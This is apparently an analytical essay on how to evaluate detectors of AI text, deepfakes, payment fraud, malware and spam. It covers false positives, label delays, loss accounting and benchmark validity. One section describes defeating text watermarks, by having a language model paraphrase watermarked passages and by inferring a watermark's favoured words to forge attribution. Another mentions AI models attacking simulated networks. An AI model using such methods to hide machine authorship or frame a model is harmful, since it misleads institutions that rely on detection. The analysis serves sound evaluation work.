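Many texts mix human and machine writing, which makes "false positive" hard to define. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of human abstracts that an AI had lightly edited, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. Whether those flags are errors depends on whether the rules allow such editing. The products' "mixed" labels raise the same problem. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found low false positive rates when it counted only "AI" verdicts, but GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" and lower-confidence verdicts also counted.

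### Writers who resemble the machine

An average false positive rate can hide errors concentrated among particular writers. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. When ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%, so AI help made them look more human. Those detectors are out of date, but style still affects some current ones. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared 135,389 academic documents before and after professional editing. The editing shifted the scores of seven of 13 detectors by a practically important amount.

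Garland shows that some of these errors are unavoidable for any detector that judges a single text. If the total variation distance between a student's writing and AI output is at most 0.05, a detector that catches 80% of AI text must also flag at least 75% of that student's own work. If one student in ten writes like that, the average false positive rate is at least 7.5%, or about 750 students in a university of 10,000.

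Garland's one in ten is an illustration, and the abstracts test allows a rough check of it. Pangram caught at least 54.8% of the AI rewrites in every field, and its true false positive rate was very probably no higher than 0.11%. By Garland's inequality, at most about 0.2% of people who write such abstracts can write within 0.05 of the AI versions. The share could be much higher among students who write short answers to the same question, because the task leaves less room for individual style.

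### Checking for a mark

A watermark is a signal that the generator deliberately adds for a detector to find. In a widely studied scheme for text, a secret key and the preceding word determine how the vocabulary is split into a "green" and a "red" list for each new word. The generator slightly favours green words, and anyone with the key can count them. If half the vocabulary is green, a human text of 200 words will contain about 100 green words. A watermarked text might contain 140, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in ten million unwatermarked texts.

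The checker can calculate that false positive rate in advance, without collecting samples of human writing. The rate also doesn't depend on whether the writer's style resembles a machine's, which removes most of the unfairness that Garland describes. The watermark moves the AI distribution away from the human one, so its designer can deliberately make the TV in the bounds large.

Attackers can make watermarks harder to detect by paraphrasing the text. In a version of their study published in 2025, Sadasivan and colleagues had another language model paraphrase watermarked passages of about 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) several times. At a false positive rate of 1%, the share of passages detected fell from 99.3% to as little as 9.7%. Human raters judged that 70% of the paraphrases preserved the content well. For a different watermarking scheme, detection fell from 98.8% to 26.4% after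 five rounds of paraphrasing. Attackers could also query a watermarked model repeatedly, infer which words its watermark favors, and write text that the checker would wrongly attribute to the model.

A different approach is to attach a provenance record to the item, a signed history showing which camera or program made it and what edits followed. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group, published version 2.4 of its standard for such records in April 2026. Schnell notes that a valid signature doesn't establish that the recorded history is true or complete. A person could, for example, retype a chatbot's essay in a program that records every keystroke. Records can also get lost, since a screenshot of a signed photograph doesn't normally carry the signature.

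Neither method helps against a generator that adds no watermark. Suppose half of all texts are AI-written, 80% of those come from generators that add a watermark, and the checker finds 95% of the watermarks. It then catches 76% of the AI texts, and 81% of the texts without a detected watermark are human. If everyone producing AI texts switches to generators that add no watermark, the checker catches nothing, and only half of the texts without a detected watermark are human. A test on watermarked samples would show no decline, because the checker would still find 95% of the watermarks.

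Sadasivan and colleagues argue that watermarking can prevent misuse only if all the major generators adopt it. Even then, people who run a model on their own computers could switch the watermark off. A watermark is strong evidence that a machine was involved, but a bank or newsroom can conclude very little from a missing one when the opponent had a choice of tools.

An alternative to detecting fakes is to sign genuine items. A fake would then lack a valid signature from a trusted source, whichever generator the attacker used. But if only 5% of genuine photographs were signed, a newsroom that rejected all unsigned ones would reject 95% of the genuine ones. Signing is better suited to closed settings, such as a bank that accepts identity photographs only from its own app.

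## Measuring outcomes in the field: fraud labels, losses and the cost of an attack

In the tests described so far, the testers knew which items were bad, or had tried to find out. A bank that wants to score a fraud detector on real payments has to wait for customers to complain, and it usually never learns whether the payments it blocked were fraudulent. Even with an accurate score, the bank wouldn't know whether criminals were stealing less.

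### Labels that come late or never

A label records whether a payment was fraudulent. Most labels come from customers who notice a payment they didn't make, so they arrive after a delay. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured this delay on a working system. Only 1% of defrauded cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraudulent payment and 30% within a day, while most were blocked within a week to ten days. Where labels depend on an investigation, *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) reports a delay of weeks to months.

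Delayed complaints make a detector look better than it is. Suppose thieves attempt 1,000 fraudulent payments in a day and the detector blocks 600 of them, a catch rate of 60%. The bank knows about those 600 at once but learns of the other 400 only as victims complain. If 30% have complained after a day, the bank knows of 120 missed frauds and calculates a catch rate of 600/720, or 83%. Once 90% have complained, the calculated rate drops to 600/960, or 62.5%. A manager who compares yesterday's rate with last month's will therefore see an improvement even if the detector has not changed.

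*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) gives the general rule that a measured score is biased if either the detector's decision or the label itself affects which labels arrive or when. Otherwise, the score is only out of date. Payment fraud scores are biased because blocking a payment affects what the bank can find out about it.

Some labels stay wrong. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) notes that some customers rarely check their card statements. A bank may therefore record a fraud they missed as a genuine payment.

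Blocked payments are a bigger problem because the bank often can't tell which ones were fraudulent. A blocked fraud causes no loss, so nobody complains, and a customer whose genuine payment is blocked may ring the bank or just pay with another card. The example above assumed that all 600 blocked payments were fraudulent, which a real bank could not know. *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) describes how completed payments eventually reveal the frauds a detector missed, while blocked payments hide its false alarms. A bank that lowers its threshold for blocking payments can therefore see missed fraud fall without seeing how many more honest customers it has refused.

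Hidden outcomes also affect what a detector learns. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) studies insurers that investigate only the claims their model ranks as most suspicious. Such a model may never learn the true pattern of fraud, because the insurers don't investigate the fraudulent claims it ranks as less suspicious.

Checking payments at random would avoid these biases, but fraud is too rare for this to work well. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026) reports fraud in about one payment in 10,000, so staff would have to check about 10,000 random payments, on average, to find one fraud.

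### Waiting for the labels

The simplest remedy is a delayed scoring window, in which the bank scores only payments old enough for most victims to have complained. A fair test must also delay the outcomes used to train the detector. Tan and colleagues did this with nine weeks of payments from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, where Ma works and Tan was an intern. They replayed the payments in date order and withheld each week's outcomes from the detectors for two weekly cycles.

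Their system uses a language model to rate each payment by comparing it with the user's recent behaviour. Once a week, another language model reviews confirmed mistakes and proposes new rules, and ordinary software accepts only the rules that past outcomes support. The table shows the results with the model Sonnet 4.6, in percentage points above or below CatBoost, a standard decision-tree method that they trained once and did not update.

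| Detector | Frauds caught | Fraud caught by value | Frauds caught in one sudden attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost with periodic retraining | +4.1 | +3.9 | +9.2 |
| Language model alone | +5.0 | −7.6 | +38.4 |
| Language model with weekly rules | +12.3 | +11.7 | +41.7 |

The sudden attack consisted of 206 coordinated low-value frauds in the eighth week. Retraining helped CatBoost little because the labels arrived too late. The language model could detect the unusual behaviour without labels.

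The language model alone caught more frauds than CatBoost, but they were worth less in total, so ranking detectors by the number of frauds caught can give a different order from ranking them by value. The comparison slightly favours the language models, which blocked about 6% of payments, while CatBoost blocked 5%. The test data included every confirmed fraud but only a sample of the genuine payments, which raised the fraud rate to 5%, so a detector's precision in the test would not carry over to live payments.

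### Letting a few suspect payments through

A bank can measure its false alarms by letting through a small random share of the payments it would otherwise block. Suppose a detector blocks 10,000 payments a month. The bank allows 100 of them, picked at random, and waits to see which are fraudulent. If 40 are, the detector has been blocking about 4,000 fraudulent and 6,000 genuine payments a month, give or take 1,000. If each fraud costs £150, the test costs £6,000.

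The bank can reduce that cost by releasing small payments more often than large ones. It must then weight each released payment by the inverse of its chance of release, so a payment with a one-in-50 chance counts as 50. Tan and colleagues released no blocked payments and instead used completed payments with the next-lower risk rating as a stand-in. This is cheaper but works only if the two groups are similar.

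Staff can also investigate a random sample, which costs working time instead of fraud losses. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, treats such checks as the evidence a bank needs before it lets a model approve or block payments alone. The model may act on a range of risk scores only if

highest plausible error rate in the checked payments + (assumed change per day × average age of the checks) ≤ the bank's limit

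Suppose the bank tolerates fraud in 1% of automatically approved payments and assumes that the rate can rise by at most 0.02 percentage points a day. If the checks are 30 days old on average, the rate may have risen by 0.6 points since then, so the checks must show a rate below 0.4%. For a single test at 95% confidence, that takes about 750 checked payments with no fraud, compared with 300 if the fraud rate never changed. If the checks are 50 days old on average, the rate may have risen by the full 1 point, so no number of checks is enough.

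Deng proves that a bank needs some assumption of this kind. Without one, even perfect labels for last month's payments don't rule out that every payment in today's range is fraudulent. The assumption is hardest to justify when attackers adapt, because they may change fastest just after the bank starts to trust its model.

Deng tested the method in date order on three public data sets. IEEE-CIS contains 590,540 online card payments, ULB-Worldline contains card payments from Europe, and Elliptic++ contains Bitcoin transactions. The labels already existed, so Deng simulated the checks by revealing some of them after a delay.

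| Data set | Handled by the model | Needing staff time |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 84.4% | 24.1% |
| ULB-Worldline | 67.4% | 46.0% |
| Elliptic++ | 81.3% | 43.1% |

The rows add up to more than 100% because staff also check some of the payments the model handles, about a tenth of them on IEEE-CIS. Too few checks delay automation, while too many use up the time it was meant to save. These figures are a best case because they assume that risk has not changed since the checks.

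Public data sets also differ from real payments. According to *Synthetic Tabular Generators Fail to Preserve Behavioral Fraud Patterns* (2026), 3.5% of the IEEE-CIS payments are fraudulent, which is 350 times the Irish rate. The Bank Account Fraud suite, introduced in *Turning the Tables* (2022), is closer to a realistic mix, with fraud in about 1% of its account applications. Its usual metric is the share of fraud caught at a false positive rate of 5%. If a detector caught half the fraud at that rate, about one in eleven of the applications it flagged would be fraudulent.

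Real applications are private, so the makers of the Bank Account Fraud suite used a GAN to generate artificial ones from an anonymised set (*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, 2024). *Synthetic Tabular Generators Fail to Preserve Behavioral Fraud Patterns* found that such generators lose signs of fraud like bursts of payments or devices shared between accounts. It used IEEE-CIS and a set of online shop purchases, so the finding may not apply fully to the suite, where each record is a single application. Deng also ran a stress test on the suite, which indicated that a bank shouldn't use the same rule across all score ranges for when to hand decisions back to staff, because the amount of evidence differs between ranges.

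### Scoring only what staff can review

A bank whose staff can check 200 alerts a day may care mainly about how many of the 200 most suspicious payments are fraudulent. If 50 are, the detector's precision among reviewed cases is 25%. This measure needs only 200 labels, which the bank gets quickly from its own staff. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) combines a model trained on this quick feedback from investigators with another trained on customers' later complaints.

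But precision among reviewed cases also depends on how much fraud there is. If reviewers check 200 cases on a day with only 20 frauds, a perfect detector would score 10%. Yeh, Lee and Pan, who work for Persona, a vendor of identity checks, argue in *Threat Domain Partitioning and Sorted Rejection Labeling* that a detector can even lower its own score by scaring attackers away. In their illustration, a new detector catches 950 fraudsters and wrongly rejects 50 good users, for a precision of 95%. Once only 40 fraudsters a day still try, the detector's precision falls to 44%, because it wrongly rejects as many good users as before. A manager might then withdraw it, although its precision fell because it had deterred fraud.

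They propose fixing the share of good users the detector may reject, because good users don't adapt to the detector. Staff sort applicants by risk score and label them from the riskiest down until they have found as many good users as the target allows. With 100,000 applicants and a target of 0.1%, they stop at the hundredth good user. If they find 60 fraudsters along the way, they label 160 cases instead of 100,000. The score at which they stop becomes the threshold. The company then applies that threshold to a stored collection of attacks, grouped by type, such as AI-generated faces, replayed videos and silicone masks, and measures the share the detector catches.

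Yeh and colleagues report significant savings in labelling, but the method works only if reviewers can recognise fraud. If reviewers mistake a good fake for a real person, they count it as a wrongly rejected user and stop too early. The threshold is then too high, and the detector lets through more fraud than the target allows. The catch rate is also measured on stored attacks, which can't adapt to the detector, although Persona keeps adding new ones. A customer comparing Persona with a rival would want a third party to choose the attacks.

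### Losses depend on attempts, success and value

A bank's owners and customers care more about losses than about detection scores. The two are connected by a simple equation:

losses = attempts × share that succeed × average value of a success

Suppose a detector improves from catching 80% of fraud to catching 90%, while the number of attempts doubles.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10,000 | 20,000 |
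| Share caught | 80% | 90% |
| Successful frauds | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Average value | £100 | £100 |
| Losses | £200,000 | £200,000 |

Losses are unchanged, but with the old detector they would have reached £400,000. The two changes may also be connected. A gang that needs 2,000 successes a month has to make twice as many attempts when its success rate halves, and it can do so if each attempt costs little.

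The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, gives the value of card fraud that banks prevented in 2025 and the value of the losses. The sum of the two is the value of attempted card fraud.

| Card fraud in Britain | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value attempted | £1,783m | £1,928m | +8% |
| Share of value that got through | 33.2% | 30.9% | −7% |
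| Losses | £592.5m | £594.9m | 0% |
| Cases with a loss | 3.41m | 3.78m | +11% |
| Average loss per case | £174 | £158 | −9% |

The share that got through fell from 38.5% in 2016 to 30.9% in 2025. Losses were almost as high in 2025 as in 2016, but people spent much more on cards, so fraud fell from 0.084% to 0.057% of card spending. The number of cases more than doubled, while the average loss per case more than halved.

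This is moderately good evidence that British banks got better at stopping card fraud. It depends on the prevented figure, which has the same labelling problem because nobody can confirm that every blocked payment was fraudulent. If a thief tries the same £500 purchase three times and the bank blocks and counts each attempt, it will record £1,500 of prevented fraud when only £500 was at stake. The detector would then look better if thieves retried more often.

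### What official loss figures show

The latest figures for the European Economic Area cover 2024, but some euro countries have more recent ones. Austria's central bank, the OeNB (2026), has published provisional data for the first half of 2026, and The Brussels Times' *Fraudulent bank transactions cost Belgians €369 million in 2025* (2026) reports the first figures from Belgium's central bank. The United States has two main totals for 2025, one from the consumer protection agency, the FTC (2026), and one from the FBI, which AARP (2026), an organisation for older Americans, summarises.

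| Place and period | Reported fraud | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| European Economic Area, 2024 | €4.2bn | +17% |
| Belgium, 2025 | €369m | +35% |
| Ireland, 2025 | €179m | +27% |
| Austria, first half of 2026 | €50.8m | +12% |
| Britain, 2025 | £1.28bn | +4% |
| United States, FTC, 2025 | about $16bn | about +25% |
| United States, FBI, 2025 | $20.9bn | +26% |

The American totals overlap because the FTC also collects reports from other agencies, so adding them up would count some losses twice. Comparisons between short periods can also mislead. Austria's losses were 12% higher than in the first half of 2025 but lower than the €70 million lost in the second half.

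Fraudsters now take much of the money through scams in which the victim authorises the payment. In Britain, losses from unauthorised fraud, such as the use of stolen card details, fell by 5% to £703 million in 2025, while losses from authorised scams rose by 19% to £576 million. In Belgium, bank transfers made up about a fifth of fraud cases but €307 million of the €369 million lost. The average fraudulent transfer was €2,392, compared with €129 for a card payment. Payment Expert's *Credit transfer fraud losses hit 2.5bn* (2025) reports that more than half the value of fraudulent credit transfers in the European Economic Area in 2024 came from deceiving the payer, after a sharp rise from 2023. In the United States, people lost the most money through bank payments, followed by cryptocurrency, although they named credit cards most often as the payment method, according to The Spokesman-Review's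 *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*.

According to the EBA, losses on European cards rose 29% to €1.33 billion in 2024, while losses on credit transfers rose 16% to €2.2 billion. Authorised scams are the larger problem in Europe, but they were not clearly growing faster than card fraud that year.

These totals are a poor measure of any detector's quality, partly because they depend on who reports. The FTC estimated that Americans actually lost $196 billion in a single year, against $12.5 billion reported in 2024, according to *Five Fraud Stats From 2025* (2026). Law enforcement agencies believe that only 2% to 6.7% of victims report their losses. If that share rose from 4% to 5% and fraud stayed the same, reported losses would rise by 25%, about as much as they rose in 2025.

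The parts of the loss equation can be more informative than the total. Reported American losses also rose by 25% in 2024. According to the FTC, the number of reports was stable, but the share of people reporting a fraud who had lost money rose from 27% to 38%, so the average loss per victim must have fallen by about 11%. Because the FTC's figures count reports rather than attempts, the higher share could mean that scams succeeded more often or that people reported fewer of the scams they saw through. In the FBI's data, complaints rose by 17% in 2025, from 859,532 to 1,008,597, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report* (2026). The average loss per complaint therefore rose by about 7%.

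Reported losses can also lag behind the scams themselves, because UK Finance counts a scam in the year it is confirmed, and victims of investment and romance scams can take years to realise what happened. Some of the 2025 losses therefore reflect how well banks were protecting people in 2023 or 2024. Britain also made banks reimburse most victims of authorised scams from October 2024, which gave victims more reason to report them.

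### Fraud that moves elsewhere

When a defence closes one route, attackers may move to another, which criminologists call displacement. British figures for authorised scams fit this pattern. In one group of scams, the victim means to pay a real person or company, but a criminal supplies different account details. Banks can now warn customers when the name and the account don't match, and losses in this group fell to about £139 million in 2025. That was under a quarter of all authorised losses, down from more than half in 2020. In the other group, the victim pays the intended person, but that person is a criminal selling fake investments or goods that don't exist. A name check can't help with these scams, and losses from them rose by 35% in 2025 to £437 million.

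A bank that measured only the fraud its name check was designed to stop would report a clear success but misjudge how safe its customers were. But these totals don't prove that the same criminals switched methods. Investment scams might have grown anyway, since UK Finance traces them largely to adverts and posts on social media, and some of the payments date from earlier years. Stronger evidence would be a rise in other scams at each bank soon after it introduced the check, with no such rise at banks that hadn't yet introduced it.

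Thieves also adapt within the same category of fraud. British banks send one-time passcodes to confirm online card payments, and criminals now trick customers into reading the codes out. UK Finance credits the codes with reducing the average loss, even though the number of cases reached a record.

### Counts of blocked attacks and discovered flaws

Companies often present the number of attacks they blocked as proof of good protection. That number can rise because the detector improved, but also because there were more attacks, attackers retried more often, or the detector blocked more legitimate items. In Britain, prevented unauthorised fraud rose by 11% in 2025 to £1.68 billion, which UK Finance reads as a sign of more attacks. According to its figures, the value of attempted fraud rose by 6% and the share stopped rose from 67% to 70%, so the rise in attempted fraud explains only about half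 of the increase.

The same doubt applies to counts by security vendors. BioCatch, which sells fraud detection, found 62% more scam attempts at nine British financial institutions in 2025, according to its foreword to UK Finance's report. National losses from authorised scams rose by only 19%. Banks may have stopped a larger share of the scams, or BioCatch's software may have detected attempts it would have missed a year earlier.

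The number of recorded software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can exploit, can rise whether new code is getting safer or less safe. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026), an article by the technology site Clubic, reports that more than 100,000 were on record for 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Such a rise could come from better tools for finding flaws, even if programmers were writing safer code than before, or from a large amount of new, flawed code.

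The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, which suggests that they have not exploited the new discoveries at an unusual rate. But if the share really stayed level, the number of exploited flaws about doubled, from less than 700 out of fewer than 50,000 to 1,400 out of 100,000. The 2026 figure could still rise, since attackers sometimes start to use a flaw long after its discovery.

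To tell whether finding flaws makes software safer, we need to know how many remain. Two teams can estimate this roughly by searching the same program independently and comparing their lists. If one finds 100 flaws, the other finds 80, and 40 appear on both lists, then the second team has found 40% of the first team's flaws. If it also found 40% of all flaws, the total is 80/0.4, or 200. The teams found 140 between them, so 60 are still undiscovered. Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way. The estimate is too low if some flaws are much easier to find than others. Two teams that use the same AI model would probably miss the same flaws, which would also make the estimate too low.

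Defenders can also compare how quickly they fix a flaw with how quickly attackers start to use it. Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until it is fixed, and publishing it before then may help attackers.

### The price of getting past a defence

Another approach is to measure what an attack costs. If *c* is the cost of one attempt and *p* is its chance of success, an attacker pays *c*/*p* on average per success, and the attack is worthwhile only if a success brings in more than that. A better detector lowers *p*. In the earlier example, raising the catch rate from 80% to 90% halves *p* and doubles the cost of each success, even though losses stay the same. The spammers who rewrote their messages faced a similar calculation.

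Attackers' costs are usually secret, but some have a market price. A CAPTCHA is a puzzle, such as distorted letters or a grid of photographs, that a website uses to keep out automated programs. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, studied businesses that solve these puzzles for a fee. Most employed people in low-wage countries, because a website could defeat a program by changing its puzzles but couldn't easily stop a person that way. Solutions cost as little as $1 per thousand. The researchers argued for judging a CAPTCHA by comparing the price of a solution with the value of what the CAPTCHA protects.

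If solving a CAPTCHA costs a tenth of a cent, the CAPTCHA doesn't protect an account that a criminal can sell for five cents. It may still stop someone from posting a million advertisements worth a hundredth of a cent each. As the price of solving falls, more kinds of abuse become profitable.

Software has since caught up with the workers. In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024) used an image-recognition model to solve every image puzzle they tried from Google's widely used system, compared with 68% to 71% in earlier attempts. They also found signs that the system relied heavily on cookies and browsing history to decide whether a visitor was human. An attacker can run such a model on an ordinary computer, so human solvers' wages no longer set the minimum cost of solving the puzzles.

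A rising price can mean that the defence is gaining or that more people want to attack. The number of sales helps to tell these apart.

| Price of a solution | Number sold | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Down | Solving has become harder, or police have shut down sellers |
| Up | Up | More attackers want solutions |
| Down | Up | Solving has become cheaper |
| Down | Down | Attackers have found another way in, or want less of what the puzzle protects |

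Only the first row suggests that the defence is gaining, and only if the price is for the same thing each year. If sellers used to solve 90% of puzzles correctly and now solve 45%, an unchanged price per attempt means each correct solution costs twice as much.

The most useful price is that of the thing the attacker wants in the end, which is seldom a solved CAPTCHA. Suppose a criminal needs working accounts on a social network, and solving the CAPTCHA costs a tenth of a cent. If the network closes 90% of fake accounts before anyone can use them, each usable account takes ten solutions on average and costs one cent. If the network also requires a phone number for each account, and a number costs five cents to rent, a usable account costs 51 cents. Halving the CAPTCHA price would then save the criminal half a cent per usable account, whereas doubling the share of fake accounts that survive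 would save more than 25 cents.

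## What fixed test sets still measure

Data on losses and prices take months to collect and reflect many causes at once, so developers still compare detectors mainly by their scores on static benchmarks. Critics say these benchmarks are misleading. Their criticism combines three claims, each of which needs a different comparison to test it.

| Claim | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|
| A static benchmark overstates how well a detector works now | One detector on the old set and on recent attacks |
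| A rising score does not show progress | Older and newer detectors on the same attacks |
| A static benchmark puts detectors in the wrong order | The order of several detectors on the old set and on recent attacks |

### Scores that are too high

Old test sets usually overstate how well a detector works now. Open-source deepfake detectors lost about half their AUC on *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, and Android malware detectors lost much of their F1 when tested under the three TESSERACT rules.

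The size of the overstatement depends on the data set. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) tested malware detectors that can leave doubtful files for a person to check. On a newer data set, every method's F1 fell over 30 months, by between 0.81 and 1.61 percentage points a month. On some older data sets, F1 stayed flat or improved, so putting an old data set in date order does not guarantee a realistic result. One method's confidence scores also became worse at separating its mistakes from its correct verdicts, with an AUC of 0.62 in the first six months and 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, in the last six.

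False alarms can also be worse than a benchmark suggests. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (2025) describes a test of detectors on only genuine photographs of faces, from three public collections. Most of the detectors often rated the photographs as almost certainly fake, and some did well on one collection and badly on another.

A static benchmark can also understate how well a product works, because operators retrain their detectors and the stored items may lack information the product would normally use, such as a sender's reputation. An old test set is most likely to overstate the performance of a detector that nobody updates and that sees only the item itself.

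### Whether rising scores show progress

If neither detector trained on the items in one column of a cross-time table, a higher score in that column is real progress on those items. In the code-review experiment, practice against an adapting attacker improved results both on a fixed set and against late attackers. Rising scores on a fixed set can therefore show progress.

A score on a fixed test set can rise for reasons unrelated to the task. If nearly all the real photographs in a set are heavily compressed and nearly all the fakes are not, a detector can score well by recognising compression. Miyachi and Uys cite an analysis that found differences in compression and resolution had distorted results on GenImage, a benchmark with millions of images from eight generators.

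*What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) proposes checking benchmarks by adding the simplest possible classifier to the output of an unmodified general-purpose model that was not trained to detect fakes. This setup performed nearly as well as specialised detectors on video, image and audio benchmarks. The paper concludes that a high score may reflect a general understanding of images or sound, with little skill at finding signs of forgery.

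The check is useful, but the evidence does not fully support that conclusion, because general-purpose models also did well on images that had circulated online, once the Georgia Tech students had tuned them properly. The result does show that a specialised detector's score means little unless its developers also report the simple classifier's score on the same set.

### Rankings on old and new sets

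A buyer who only wants to pick the best detector can tolerate inflated scores, as long as the detectors are ranked correctly. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether they are in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* They took 1,830 real clips of events such as wars and disasters and used nine video generators to continue each one from its first frame, producing 16,056 fakes. Seven conventional detectors had AUCs between 0.676 and 0.986 on public sets. On the new clips, their average AUCs ranged from 0.439 to 0.573.

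For six of these detectors, the order on an older public set barely matched the order on the newer generators. The Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree, was 0.26. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. If *d* is the difference between a detector's two ranks and *n* is the number of detectors, then

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

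The correlation would be 0.26 if, for example, the six detectors, listed from best to worst on the old set, ranked fifth, first, fourth, second, third and sixth on the new clips. But six detectors are too few to support a firm conclusion. Ordering them at random gives a correlation at least this high about a third of the time, and chance could also produce one this low even if the true agreement were much stronger. All six were also close to guessing on the new clips, so their order there hardly matters and a buyer should choose none of them.

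The result is clearer for Windows malware. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained 30 detectors on the same data and tested them on files from the same period and on files collected five years later. On files from the same period, neural networks that read a program's raw bytes rivalled detectors built on features chosen by experts, but most of the networks did not keep up that performance on the later files. A test set from the training period alone would therefore have hidden the main difference between the two designs. Similarly, in the Android tests, MaMaDroid had the best published scores but did worst of the three detectors under realistic rules.

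A detector that starts ahead will eventually fall behind one whose performance declines more slowly. If one detector starts 10 points ahead but loses 1.61 points a month, and another loses 0.81, the second overtakes it after about a year. Those rates are the fastest and slowest declines in the 30-month malware study.

How detectors rank can also depend on how researchers average the later scores. Ponte and colleagues object that area under time, the TESSERACT measure, ignores how many files each period contains. Suppose detector A has an F1 of 0.9 in a period with 9,000 files and 0.5 in a period with 1,000, while detector B scores 0.75 in both. The plain average puts B ahead, 0.75 to 0.70, but weighting by the number of files puts A ahead, 0.86 to 0.75. Weighting is better if the file counts reflect what users encounter, but they may only reflect what the people who compiled the dataset could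 find.

*Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) shows that the same method can score quite differently depending on where researchers divide the data into training and test periods, an effect it calls "temporal luck". It recommends repeating the test with several successive divisions and averaging the results.

A fixed test can still rank detectors correctly. In the re-attack test on fake accounts, the four detectors ranked in the same order against attackers who had prepared in advance as against attackers who adapted to each one. On familiar campaigns, with no adapting attacker, the static detector came second when it should have come last. Old test sets seem least reliable for comparing different kinds of detector, or a detector trained against responsive opponents with one that wasn't.

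### Arguments against any fixed test

Some researchers think that no fixed test can measure protection against an opponent who adapts. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, starts from the usual practice of training a model, freezing it and then using it indefinitely. A test set measures how often the model errs on separate, independently chosen items. An attacker can instead try items until one gets through and then send copies of it. If the model's error rate is *r* and the attacker can submit *m* items, the share that succeeds is about

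(*m* − 1/*r*) / *m*

If a detector has an error rate of 2% and an attacker has 10,000 items to send, the attacker needs 50 tries on average to find a mistake. The attacker can then exploit the same mistake for the other 9,950, so 99.5% of the items get through. Halving the error rate to 1% only lowers that share to 99%, and keeping the share to 5% would take an error rate of about one in 10,000. A deepfake detector that is 99% accurate on a test set could therefore do very badly in practice. Someone who wants to damage a politician can upload many fakes from anonymous accounts and spread the one that passes, which people might trust more because it passed.

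This is a good argument against treating an error rate as a measure of security, but it applies equally to a test set collected yesterday. It also depends on what happens to an attacker who fails. Goodfellow contrasts the uploader with someone who tries to fool the face recognition system at a guarded building and risks arrest at each attempt. A low error rate does deter that person.

Goodfellow's remedy is a model that keeps changing after release. Spam filters that learn from users' reports already do this to some extent. But Goodfellow concedes that nobody can yet verify in advance that a model's future updates will be reliable, whereas developers can check a frozen model rigorously. A model that changes every day needs a daily check on known items, which a fixed test set can provide.

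Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, argues more broadly that some tasks people do entirely on computers are hard to automate reliably, partly because opponents adapt, so that "every solution reshapes the problem". Li relies on Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and concludes that no fixed metric can capture a target that moves in response. Fraud detection is one of Li's examples.

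Li also lists spam classification among the tasks that AI handles well, with clear right answers and plenty of training data, yet says elsewhere that spammers on a small hobby forum will adapt to every detection method within weeks. Both can be true, since operators of the best filters keep updating them and so still stop almost all spam. Adaptation makes old scores outdated, but the task can still be measured. Li's conclusion also conflates the metric with the test items. A re-attack test keeps the metric and the attacker's budget fixed and lets the items change.

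*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) mentions spam filtering as an older problem that researchers could define clearly. An attack succeeds if the filter lets the spam through. Defending a chatbot is vaguer, because people disagree about which answers are harmful, the attacker may type anything, and companies change their models without notice. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an attack worked. A defence that used the same judge to block answers would get a perfect score, even if the judge missed many harmful answers.

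Detector tests can have a milder form of the same flaw. For example, commercial detectors helped label the audio in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*. Rando and colleagues accept that studying messy, realistic attacks is worthwhile when the harm is clear. Their argument also partly supports fixed tests, because for scientific understanding they recommend narrow, well-defined problems on which researchers can measure progress and compare methods.

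### What only a fixed set can do

Anyone can rerun a fixed test set and check the result. A fixed set also shows regressions, or abilities that a new version has lost. Suppose a filter catches 950 of 1,000 stored attacks and its successor catches 955. The successor may catch 45 attacks that the old filter missed but miss 40 that the old filter caught. If those 40 all belong to one bank scam, the company should hold back the update. Testing the two versions on different samples would not reveal this loss.

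A fixed test set also lets researchers compare systems from different years on the same scale. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has built "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on the same two ranges, one with 32 steps and one with seven.

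### Tests built from old systems' failures

Replacing an old set with a harder one can cause the opposite error, making older systems look worse than they are. Suppose filters A and B each catch 90% of 10,000 spam messages, and their mistakes are unrelated. If someone builds a "hard" set from the 1,000 messages A missed, A scores 0% on it and B about 90%, although the two are equally good. The EMBER2024 challenge set raises this problem for the antivirus products whose failures defined it.

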